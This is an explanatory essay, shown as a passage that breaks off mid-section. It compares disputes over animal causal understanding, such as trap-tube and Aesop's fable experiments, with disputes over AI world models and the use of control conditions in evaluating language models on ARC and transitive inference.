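# Animal causal understanding and AI world models: what one dispute can teach the other

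## What the two disputes are about

One of the longest-running arguments in comparative psychology, the study of cognition across species, is about animals' understanding of causes. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, but psychologists disagree about how much these animals grasp of why the tools work. The animals may represent things like force, weight and support, or they may represent only what they can see and feel and which events usually follow which. Artificial intelligence researchers now have a similar argument about neural networks. A network that predicts text or video well may have learned an internal model of the world that produced its data, or it may have learned many shortcuts that happen to give right answers.

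Researchers have doubted apes' folk physics (their everyday understanding of what supports, pushes or blocks what) since the 1910s, when the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched captive chimpanzees try to stack boxes. Sultan, the best problem solver among them, held a second box beside the first, then in the air diagonally above it. *Events and Causal Mappings Modeled in Conceptual Spaces* recounts Köhler's conclusion that "there is practically no statics to be noted in the chimpanzee".

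### The claim of Folk Physics for Apes

The modern dispute dates from *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), in which Daniel Povinelli of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette reported a five-year study of seven chimpanzees. He and his colleagues taught the animals simple tool problems, then changed the problems to find out what the chimpanzees understood about why the tools worked. *Of apes & men* (Povinelli, 2004) states his conclusion most plainly. He argues that humans and chimpanzees both form innumerable concepts about observable things, many of them identical in the two species, but that only humans also form concepts about things that cannot be observed.

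For example, when one ball hits another and the second rolls off, an observer sees motion, then contact, then motion. People also infer that the first ball passed a force to the second, though no one has ever seen the force. Povinelli pairs each such concept with an observable "ambassador" that accompanies it. Gravity goes with downward trajectories, physical connection with degree of contact, and weight with the stretch felt in muscles and tendons under a load. In ordinary life the two nearly always occur together, so an animal that tracks only the ambassador will mostly do the right thing.

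The experiments therefore had to distinguish between the two. In one, the chimpanzees learned to hook a ring with a tool and drag in a platform that carried food. They then chose between an arrangement in which the tool was connected to the object and one in which the tool only touched the object. They did not favour the real connection, and any type of contact was generally enough for them.

Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, puts the distinction in more technical terms. First-order representations refer stably to objects and events that the senses can detect, and to the relations among them. Higher-order representations pick things out by the role they play, which is the same across situations that look nothing alike. His standard example is <force>, and he writes such concepts in angle brackets to show that he means the idea and not the thing. A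 shove, a falling branch and a taut rope don't look or feel alike, but force plays the same role in explaining all three.

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) extended the claim from physics to nearly every domain of thought. They argued that animals are good at relations they can perceive, but only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look little alike.

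Penn and colleagues argue that baboons that seem to understand "same" and "different" could instead be estimating how varied a display is. Baboons can learn to match one display of identical icons to another, and one display of mixed icons to another. A standard measure of variety is entropy, $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the display that icon $i$ takes up. Identical icons score 0 however many there are, while sixteen different icons score 4 bits and two different icons score only 1. In an experiment by Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned the task with sixteen icons, and the experimenters then cut the number of icons in the sample display to two. The people's scores hardly changed. The baboons kept their score on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" ones, as one would expect if they had been judging variety. Two baboons are not many, but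 this asymmetry is hard to explain if they had the concepts of same and different.

Penn and colleagues find no compelling evidence that animals form tacit theories about unobservable mechanisms, look for explanations for anomalies, reason back from effects to unobserved causes, or use knowledge of mechanisms to tell genuine causes from spurious ones. They go further and claim "compelling evidence of an absence". The strength of the thesis has varied. The 2000 book held that chimpanzees appear to know "very little (if anything)" about unobservable phenomena. By 2020 Povinelli was describing the book's claim as one about resources that *might* not be available to chimpanzees.

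### What the other side holds

Most comparative psychologists of the period believed in continuity between human and animal minds. Irene Pepperberg, known for her work with parrots, wrote in 2005 that decades of field and laboratory tests had shown that animals' problem-solving capacities "form a continuum with those of humans". Wasserman (2008) replied to Penn and colleagues in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, placing them in a long line of people who had proclaimed human uniqueness and suggesting that they may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do.

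Field researchers base their case on what wild chimpanzees do. Boesch and Boesch-Achermann calculated that choosing an appropriate hammer saves a nut-cracking chimpanzee 30 to 43 per cent of its energy, and held that understanding cause and effect lets the animals anticipate their actions and choose tools to suit a purpose. Sanz and colleagues watched chimpanzees pull a plant stem through half-closed teeth, often several times over, to fray its end into a brush for termite fishing. They inferred that the chimpanzees had a "mental template" of the finished tool. Povinelli does not dispute the observations, but he objects that a chimpanzee with first-order representations alone would do all of this too.

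Experimenters argue that if apes merely attach cues to rewards, they should learn an arbitrary cue as easily as an equally reliable one that makes causal sense. *Intuitive optics* reports that chimpanzees new to the task used shadows to locate hidden food. Within the same number of trials, they failed to learn to use a rubber patch that looked much like a shadow and predicted the food just as perfectly. The experimenters had matched the timing of the two cues, but they acknowledged that a moving silhouette might have caught the animals' attention better.

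Weight is one of Povinelli's own examples of an unobservable, and results on weight also count against him. Hanus and Call found that captive chimpanzees can work out where food is from its effect on a balance. *Do chimpanzees anticipate an object's weight?* cites that finding and describes Povinelli's own test as inconclusive. In that test, chimpanzees lifted boxes of equal weight but different sizes. A paper on birds states its claim in its title, *New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements in a breeze*.

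The shadow experiment seriously weakens the idea that chimpanzees learn cues indiscriminately. It weakens Povinelli's position less, because shadows are visible and chimpanzees see them move with objects throughout their lives. The tilt of a balance is also visible. In *Inferring Unseen Causes*, Civelek, Call and Seed (2020) still described it as controversial whether apes go beyond associative learning when they exploit causes. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof, and arguments on both sides refer to Morgan's canon, the rule against crediting an animal with a higher process where a lower one would explain its behaviour.

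### Networks that predict, and three things called a world model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one to predict, engineers give it a stretch of data, such as the opening words of a sentence, and the network computes a probability for every possible next item. A training program compares these probabilities with the item that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would have given that item a higher probability. The usual penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the true next item. The penalty is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 and becomes very large as $p$ approaches 0. The program repeats this process an enormous number of times. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their training this way, on text split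 into short chunks called tokens. Developers usually add later rounds of training on feedback.

The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output. The penalty is not defined in terms of streets, game boards or falling cups, so if the activations come to encode them, they do so because the encoding improves prediction. People disagree about whether activations encode such things, and the argument gets muddled because "world model" has at least three meanings.

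In robotics and game playing, a world model is often a simulator used for planning. It takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. An agent can run it several steps ahead to compare the outcomes of different plans before acting. Because designers build the simulator in deliberately, people dispute how accurate it is but not whether it exists.

In the debate about language models, "world model" usually refers to an internal encoding that nobody built in. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, concede that the field has no agreed definition and settle on internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. The best-known candidate is in Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and whose activations encode the position on the board. To count as a world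 model, an encoding should also be something the network uses to produce its behaviour, because information it does not use cannot explain its output.

People also apply the phrase to systems whose outputs fit together as if they came from a single world. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo got the label because their clips appear to obey physical laws and keep objects stable from frame to frame. Gupta and Pruthi point out that producing plausible footage is different from having an internal record of states and transitions.

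Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. A planning simulator can predict well even if its internal variables don't correspond to anything people would call an object. A network can encode a game position and still make moves that are inconsistent with it. And a system's outputs may be consistent only because nobody has yet asked a question that would produce a contradiction.

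### Two contrasts that people run together

Suppose a chimpanzee rakes in an apple with a stick. It may have only a learned contingency, that a certain movement at a certain apparatus brings food, without representing why the food arrives. It may instead represent the stick, the apple and the contact between them, so that it can cope when the stick is thicker or the apple is green. Or it may represent the force that the stick transmits as the same thing that acts in a push or a tug on a rope.

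The disputes involve two questions: (a) whether an animal or AI system has any internal model or has only learned contingencies, and (b) whether such a model represents unobservable causes or only perceptible relations. Evidence that an ape does more than repeat rewarded movements helps answer (a) but does not by itself help answer (b).

Povinelli complains that his field keeps treating the two as one, and calls this the "False Contrast Models Problem". His favourite example comes from social cognition. In 2006, Hare and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would hide their approach to food from a human competitor. They offered two explanations, an inflexible reliance on cues and a theory of mind. They left out the middle option, a flexible animal that reasons about postures, faces and barriers without any idea of what another creature sees.

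Povinelli holds that middle view of chimpanzees. He describes Candy, one of the original seven, using a coconut to crush a mango. Her representations of the objects survive distraction, so she can look away at a squabble between her companions without forgetting what she knows about coconuts. They are also abstract, since an ape that has learned to open a pecan can apply what it learned to a walnut. She can recombine them in pursuit of a goal, and she keeps updating the likely consequences of many possible actions. Penn and colleagues likewise write that there is "ample evidence" against traditional associationist models of animals' causal cognition. On contrast (a), then, Povinelli's view is favourable to the animals. His doubts are all about (b), and he has since come to think that no behavioural test of the current kind could resolve them.

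By comparison, the usual claim about networks looks more modest than it sounds. Gupta and Pruthi define a world model in terms of objects, states and rules of change, as opposed to surface correlations, which is contrast (a). Candy and her coconut easily meet this definition. Saying that a network has a world model in this sense may therefore credit it with no more than Povinelli credits to a chimpanzee, and he doubts that she has any idea of force.

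However, "perceptible" has no settled meaning for a network. Othello-GPT receives lists of moves and never a picture of the board, so the board is in one way hidden from it, as force is hidden from an ape. But the moves fully determine the position, and the network's encoding of the board serves only one game. A higher-order representation in Povinelli's sense would have to play the same explanatory role across situations that differ on the surface. The board encoding doesn't show whether the network has such a representation.

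Gupta and Pruthi make a point close to contrast (b), using a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter in which a huge arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone runs it with the number 641 and asks why a certain domino never falls. With a model that tracks each domino, one can answer that its neighbours never fell, and that their neighbours never fell either. The explanation for the whole pattern is that 641 is prime, which no domino displays. Gupta and Pruthi object to adding "641 is prime" to the states that the model tracks, because if any abstract idea may count as a state, the hypothesis that a network has a world model becomes very hard to refute. The parallel with apes is loose, since primality is not a cause in the way that force is, but the example shows that a complete record of visible states can leave out what explains them.

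| | Chimpanzees and other animals | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of learning | Handling objects and watching others, on top of evolved dispositions | Text, game moves or images, with a penalty for bad predictions |
| Contrast (a): the lower account | Learned contingencies between cues or actions and rewards | Surface correlations and narrow heuristics |
| Contrast (a): the richer account | Stable, abstract first-order representations, which Povinelli grants | An internal encoding of objects, states and rules of change |
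| Contrast (b): the further claim | Representations of force, weight or gravity, which Povinelli doubts | Seldom tested as such; Gupta and Pruthi's dominoes come near it |

### The case for borrowing methods

Some researchers want the study of AI systems to adopt the practices of animal research. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that psychological tests built for people may hide a capacity that an AI system has, or suggest one that it lacks. Animal psychologists made both mistakes and developed tools to guard against them.

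Dogs supply the case of a hidden capacity. Early studies concluded that dogs do not keep track of objects out of sight. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container to a new place that the dog could not see, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly. Later work found that the container itself was distracting them, and several other measures now suggest that dogs do track hidden objects. (This is a success on contrast (a) only. A treat behind a screen is a perceptible thing that happens to be out of view.)

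The journal version of the argument, *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, compares the dogs with language models that make mistakes when adding large numbers. These models receive digits in chunks, and chunks counted from the left may not match place value. For example, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while a person would group it as 1, 234 and 567. Forcing the model to chunk numbers from the right greatly improved its results, so a good part of the failure came from the format of the question rather than an inability to do arithmetic.

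Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the opposite mistake with Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that tapped out answers to sums with its hoof. Its owner was unknowingly giving it cues. Their AI example is an image classifier that names objects as accurately as a person but fails when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. It had been relying mostly on textures and patterns. In both cases, observers missed the real mechanism partly because a human would not do the task that way. Voudouris and colleagues propose listing rival explanations, including ones nobody would consider for a human subject, and designing the test so that those explanations predict different results.

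## Control conditions: ruling out simpler ways to pass a test

A control condition is a version of a test that separates rival explanations in this way. Clever Hans is the standard teaching example, partly because the first control people tried on him ruled out the wrong thing.

In 1904 admirers called Hans "the first thinking animal". He seemed able to do sums, tell the time, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected that his trainer was passing him the answers, but Hans could perform with the trainer absent, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. However, the trainer's absence didn't rule out signals from whoever was asking the questions.

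By 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried. Melanie Mitchell holds up his experiments as a model for AI research in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

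The logic can be put in terms of odds. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that Hans calculates, $H_2$ the hypothesis that he reads faces, and $E$ the result of a test. Then

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If the questioner knows the sum, a right answer is predicted both by the hypothesis that the horse can add ($H_1$) and by the hypothesis that he is responding to the questioner's cues ($H_2$). $P(E\mid H_1)/P(E\mid H_2)$ is then about 1, and a thousand right answers leave the odds where they were. If the questioner doesn't know the sum, only $H_1$ predicts a right answer, so a few trials can decide between the two. A significance test can't replace this control, because it only compares the horse's score with chance, and both hypotheses predict a better score than chance when the questioner knows the sum.

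Heyes and Dickinson (1990), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, similarly argue that identifying the mental state behind an action requires knowing "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different". This is a problem for evidence from the wild, such as the nut-cracking observations, because field researchers can rarely repeat an event with one thing changed.

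### The trap tube

For many years the usual laboratory test of causal understanding in primates was the trap tube, a transparent horizontal tube with food inside. A hole halfway along its floor opens into a small closed well, the trap. The animal has a stick that fits into either end of the tube. If the food is to the left of the hole, pushing from the left drops it into the trap, while pushing from the right passes the stick over the hole and drives the food out of the left end.

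Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this task to four capuchins, South American monkeys that are skilled with tools, and reported in 1994 that only one learned to solve it. She may have understood that food falls into holes, or she may have learned only to put the stick into the end farther from the food, which always works when the trap is in the middle. The experimenters then rotated the tube so that the trap pointed upwards and nothing could fall into it. The monkey still put the stick into the farther end, as she would if she were following the distance rule.

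For chimpanzees, experimenters moved the trap to one side and put the food in the middle of the tube, so that a distance rule would not favor either end. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, chimpanzees could still pass by following a simple rule, such as always pushing the food away from the trap. They tended to do that even when the trap was inverted and harmless.

The inverted tube is weaker evidence than it looks, because an animal that keeps pushing away from the harmless trap still gets the food. If an animal that understood the trap became indifferent between the two ends, it would choose the "avoiding" end ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. If it understood the trap but kept a habit that had always worked, it would do so nearly every time. The control therefore depends on an assumption about how an animal with understanding behaves when either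 choice gets the food. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* points out that adult humans have also failed critical controls for this task. In later versions, an animal can lose the food by simply avoiding anything that resembles a trap. The tilting tube for dogs in *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience* has a working trap on one side of the food and a harmless lookalike on the other, so a dog can't use that rule to choose a side.

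### Stones, water and trial-by-trial records

Experiments with birds seemed to offer a cleaner test, based on Aesop's fable of the thirsty crow that drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water. Food floats out of reach in a tube of water, and the bird can drop objects in. Experimenters vary one feature at a time. For example, the bird may choose between a tube of water and a tube of sand, with food at the same height in each, or between objects that sink and objects that float.

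Rooks chose large stones over small ones and water over sawdust. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* adds that two of four Eurasian jays learned to prefer water to sawdust over 15 trials, while the other two took no interest. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, New Caledonian crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones and solid objects to hollow ones. They failed when the choice depended on tube width and when the apparatus hid the connection between the stones and the food.

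Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, pooled the records of individual trials across the birds in each article. They argued that an initial preference for useful objects, plus trial-and-error learning during the test, may account for the results on key versions of the task. A total score can hide such learning. A bird that guesses for ten trials and then chooses correctly for ten would score 15 out of 20 on average, which pure guessing reaches only about 2 per cent of the time. The result would count as statistically significant even though the bird started with no idea which tube to use.

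Hennefield and colleagues also pointed out in 2018 that the birds did not carry over what they had learned from one version of the task to the next. Anyone who understood displacement would see every version as a way of raising water. They concluded that the experiments can't distinguish trial-and-error learning from causal reasoning.

Even a bird that chooses correctly on its first try might simply prefer familiar objects. New Caledonian crows with no experience of the task did not spontaneously drop stones into the water, so experimenters now train birds beforehand to drop stones into tubes. The training stones look and feel more like the heavy, solid objects that work in the test than like the light or hollow ones that don't.

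The experimenters Jelbert, Taylor and Gray had conceded some of this before the re-analyses appeared, writing that two rival explanations were still open. One was this bias towards certain objects, and the other was perceptual-motor feedback, in which a bird repeats whatever action it sees bringing the food closer. But they argued that crows and their relatives seem to learn better from causal information than from arbitrary information. For example, New Caledonian crows quickly learned to choose large objects and water-filled tubes, but failed to learn to use the same items when the items merely marked where food was hidden.

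The tests with a hidden connection support the same argument. In the U-tube test, a stone dropped into one of two coloured tubes raises the food in a third, narrower tube through a hidden pipe. One colour predicts success perfectly, so a bird that can learn any reliable cue should succeed. Almost all the birds failed, and *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality* takes this as a sign that they rely to some degree on causal cues. But the food moves in a different place from where the stone lands, which could also slow associative learning.

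A 2016 follow-up, *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, found that object bias affected crows' choices but not children's. This bias can't explain a preference between two tubes, since the bird drops the same stones into either one. The main alternative explanation for that preference is trial and error.

### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, tried to apply this approach to language models. They recommend five principles: design controls adversarially, vary the stimuli, study the types of failure, keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism, and adapt the test to the subject. Mitchell's six principles overlap heavily with these, but she adds that researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in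 animals and machines, and should welcome negative results.

Two animal studies show what adversarial controls involve. In a 1967 experiment by Farrer, chimpanzees saw a picture and after a short delay had to pick the same picture from several. They got more than 90 per cent right. Further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which situation, rather than matching the pictures. Brannon and Terrace (2000) wanted to know whether macaques could judge the number of items in a display. More items usually means more ink, so they held the inked area constant. That made the items smaller whenever there were more of them, which gave the monkeys another cue, so Brannon and Terrace varied item size as well and ended up with seven sets of stimuli.

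Rane and colleagues' own experiment tested transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Many animals can do something like it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, made no mistakes on the simplest questions. The researchers then gave it chains of seven items, stated as six neighbouring pairs, and asked about every possible pair. Some prompts used the word "bigger" and others used the symbol ">".

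The choice of items was the important control. When the items were animals in their true order of size, GPT-4o could use learned facts about animals, and it scored 97 per cent. It scored 92 per cent on random strings of characters, where those facts could not help. When the prompt listed the animals in reverse order of size, so that relying on those facts would give the wrong answer, it scored 78 per cent.

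The last experiment removed "bigger" and copied a procedure from animal laboratories. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was correct. The training pairs were neighbours in a hidden order of seven words, and the earlier word was always correct. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five of the ten trials given. On new pairs, such as the second word against the sixth, it scored 40 per cent, roughly chance. Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o lacks a generalisable ability for transitive inference.

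That conclusion seems too strong. Six of the 21 possible pairs were in the prompt, but even if GPT-4o got all six right, a 92 per cent average over all pairs implies about 89 per cent on the rest. The items were random strings, so knowledge of animals can't explain that score. The final experiment never told the model that the words had an order, and "correct" need not be transitive. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. GPT-4o may therefore have failed to guess that there was an order, rather than failed to reason about one. The reversed lists are more informative, because they show that prior knowledge interferes with the model's use of the premises.

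### Right grids with the wrong rules

Mitchell's own group studied a more prominent test. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Models normally receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. By the end of 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88 per cent on one set of these puzzles. (o3 is a "reasoning model", a language model that generates long intermediate working before it answers.)

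Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models get right answers for the intended reasons. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, is the source of the figures in Mitchell's keynote. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier items built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

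In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant wrote exactly that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the value of the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fits the examples but relies on digits that were meant to be arbitrary, and it produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle the task was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes, and Claude looked for the colour with the lowest density. That rule would have worked on every test grid provided for the puzzle, so checking accuracy alone could not have revealed it.

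The results below are for text input, with models allowed to run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule (share of correct grids) | Unintended rule that fits | Incorrect rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Humans | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

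Mitchell summarises the share of correct grids for which the solver gave the intended rule as about 70 per cent for models and about 90 per cent for humans. The human figure is 91.1 per cent if one leaves out the rules that nobody could classify, and 74.0 per cent if one counts them all as misses. In the second case, people miss the intended rule on 26 per cent of their correct grids, which is hardly better than o3 and Gemini (27 and 28 per cent) and worse than Claude. It's unlikely that all the unclassified rules were wrong, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

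The comparison also lacks a control, because the people saw coloured pictures and the models saw digits, which only the models could exploit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version. They reply that they are disputing the inference from high scores to humanlike abstraction, and for that it's enough that models often score well without such abstraction.

The grid matched the model's stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the team examined, so the rules were usually related to the answers. But this doesn't show that the model used the rule to get its answer, because a rule composed afterwards to fit the answer would match just as well. The rules also varied between runs. On a subset of 48 items that each model attempted three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of cases. The percentages therefore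 describe tendencies rather than a fixed strategy for each puzzle.

With pictures as input, accuracy instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. It stated the rule for 40.0 per cent of the items but produced a correct grid for only 29.2 per cent, because it often misread the image, for instance by getting the size of the grid wrong.

Beger and colleagues also ran a preliminary control that didn't depend on stated rules. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the structure of every puzzle unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public ARC evaluation set fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 per cent in another. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits. The grids may also be harder to read because the model's software splits strings of punctuation into tokens less conveniently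 than digits. Testing several sets of symbols would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Trivial baselines

A more direct check is to give the test to a trivial baseline, something that certainly lacks the capacity. If the baseline passes, then passing doesn't show that an animal or a network has the capacity. Random guessing is the simplest baseline, and it does better on some ARC-style puzzles than one might expect. One ConceptARC item had only two plausible outputs, a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a solver that guessed between them without knowing the principle would be right about half the time.

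In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of luck by generating 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles but all ten right in only 23.17 per cent. Its average accuracy was 63.48 per cent. If every answer were an independent draw at that rate, it would get all ten right about 1 per cent of the time. If it either knew a puzzle's rule and solved every grid or didn't and solved none, it would get all ten right about 63 per cent of the time. The actual result falls between the two. Some failures may be slips in writing out a large grid, since one wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

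They also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on these puzzles alone. It has about 18 million parameters, compared with 27 billion for the Qwen model. VARC completely solved 2 per cent of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and 58.3 per cent when given 24, more than any of the large models. The large models saw only three examples and had no training on the puzzles, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But VARC's result shows that a network can score highly on these puzzles without any broad understanding of the world, given enough examples of each one.

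Mondorf and colleagues used a baseline for their internal measurements too. They checked whether puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produce similar activations in Qwen. In a comparison restricted to visually similar puzzles, two puzzles with the same operation had more similar activations than two with different operations 71.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. But the same comparison using simple visual features of the grids, with no language model, gave 59.96 per cent. Surface features could therefore account for nearly half of the margin above chance.

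For decades, researchers have had trivial baselines for transitive inference, in the form of simple associative models and small neural networks that make transitive choices after the same training as the animals. In the seven-word task, for example, the first word always wins and the last always loses. Once a learner reliably picks the first word over the second, it stops picking the second word in the only pairing where that word loses, so a larger share of its choices of the second word are rewarded. Effects like this can spread inwards from the ends and leave the words with values in roughly the right order. A pigeon could therefore pass the test without reasoning about order.

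A similar baseline would be useful for GPT-4o's written chains. If a prompt lists the pairs in order, a program that always picks the item mentioned first will score 100 per cent. Shuffling the pairs would defeat it. If a baseline passes, we can't tell from the test whether the animal or the model uses the same method.

### How often each field runs controls

Mitchell calls designing controls for alternative strategies perhaps the most important of her principles and says that AI evaluation largely ignores it. She illustrates it with a dispute about human infants. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down, and that control displays ruled out a mere liking for upward motion. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the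 hindering scenes, infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied in 2015 that the new displays may have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

AI evaluation has few comparable sequences. Beger and colleagues say that nearly all evaluations on ARC and similar tests report accuracy alone. Mitchell thinks testing models on varied versions of a problem is becoming more common, but she sees little of the repeated challenge and reply she admires in psychology. These are the impressions of people who want the field to change, and none of them offers a count. Animal research isn't a perfect model either, since the Aesop's-fable literature had grown to more than 30 experiments before Ghirlanda and Lind re-analysed the individual trials.

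Controls are far easier to run on models than on animals, so difficulty doesn't explain the difference. Beger and colleagues collected 5,760 answers for their main analyses, with the model starting afresh for each one, while the inverted-tube result in capuchins came from one monkey. A model's parameters don't change between test questions, so an experimenter can run a hundred controls without teaching it anything, although published controls may end up in a later model's training data. A bird learns from every trial, including the controls, which is why the argument about the crows centered on the order of their choices.

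## Transfer to changed problems

Practice on a task teaches whatever predicted success there, which may be the cause or only something correlated with it. A transfer test keeps the causal structure of the practised problem and changes its surface features. An animal that has learned to pull away from a black disc should go back to guessing when the disc no longer marks the trap, while one that has learned that solid things block food should keep succeeding. The same reasoning applies to networks, which can score almost perfectly on unseen examples of their training task by using regularities that hold only in that task.

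How much a transfer test reveals depends on which surface features it changes. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes tests in which an animal pulls one of two cloths or strings, one that reaches the food and one with a gap in it. Cotton-top tamarins mostly kept choosing correctly when experimenters changed the cloth's colour, texture and shape. Pigeons that had learned one version failed when the material changed shape and colour. The tamarins had evidently learned something more general, but they could have solved almost all the new versions by following a single visual rule, avoiding any gap between themselves and the food.

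In their own experiment, Seed and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the visible cue but removing its causal role. Six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between a whole string and a broken one, and eight of the twelve learned to pull the whole one. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the experimenters stuck a whole string and a broken string on top of it, directly above the real ones. The gap on the lid predicted the food perfectly, but none of the apes learned to use it in 100 trials, including those that were already using the gap in the real strings. The apes that chose correctly between the real strings had therefore learned more than what a gap looks like. This need not have been an idea of connection in Povinelli's higher-order sense, since apes have a lifetime of seeing what happens when they pull on things.

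### Rooks and the two-trap tube

With the inverted trap tube, an animal can keep avoiding a harmless trap because it gets the food either way. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks, Corvus frugilegus*, Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006) used a tube in which the wrong choice loses the food. The tube has two traps, and the bird has to pull the food towards one or the other. A black disc at the bottom of a trap seals it, so the food gets stuck. A disc at the top lets the food slide across, and a trap with no disc lets the food drop out underneath.

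| Design | The two traps | Other change | What gets the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disc at bottom; disc at top | None | Sliding it across the disc at the top and out of the end |
| B | Disc at bottom; no disc | None | Dropping it through the trap with no disc |
| C | Disc at top; no disc | Plugs in both ends of the tube | Dropping it through the trap with no disc |
| D | Disc at top; no disc | Tube rests on the shelf | Sliding it across the disc at the top and out of the end |

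Seven of eight rooks learned the first design they met, A or B, in 30 to 140 trials, and then solved the other immediately. But a bird can solve both by avoiding the trap with the disc at the bottom. Designs C and D leave out that trap and combine the two that had been harmless. Both have the disc at the top, but the bird has to pull away from it in C and towards it in D, so no fixed response to the disc can solve both. Over 20 trials of each design, six of the seven birds performed at chance, and one female solved both.

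The one rook that passed both transfer designs probably wasn't lucky. If passing means at least 15 correct out of 20 on each, a guessing bird would pass both about once in 2,300 attempts, so the chance that any of seven would do so is about 0.3 per cent. But she could have succeeded with a rule such as "move the food where it has a clear way out", which works for all four designs and involves only surfaces that a rook can see. Tebbich and colleagues themselves suggest that she may have abstracted a rule without understanding any unobservable force. The other six birds' failures are just as informative, because all seven would have looked equally good on designs A and B alone.

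Chimpanzees did much the same when Seed and colleagues gave eight of them a box version that they could work with their fingers. One chimpanzee passed both C and D. The experimenters then built a new version that differed from the box in size, shape, colour and material. The experienced chimpanzees solved it quickly, while only one of a group of newcomers solved it within 150 trials. The experienced animals had clearly transferred something they learned from the box, even though most of them had failed C and D. They may have understood barriers, or they may have formed a habit of watching the traps instead of the many other things they could see.

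### Crows from the tube to the table

New Caledonian crows have made the most striking transfer so far. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) looks back on experiments that Taylor's team published in 2009. Three of six crows learned to solve a trap tube, and those three still solved it after the experimenters removed obvious but irrelevant features, such as a blue rim around the hole. With the tube upside down, they showed no preference for either end.

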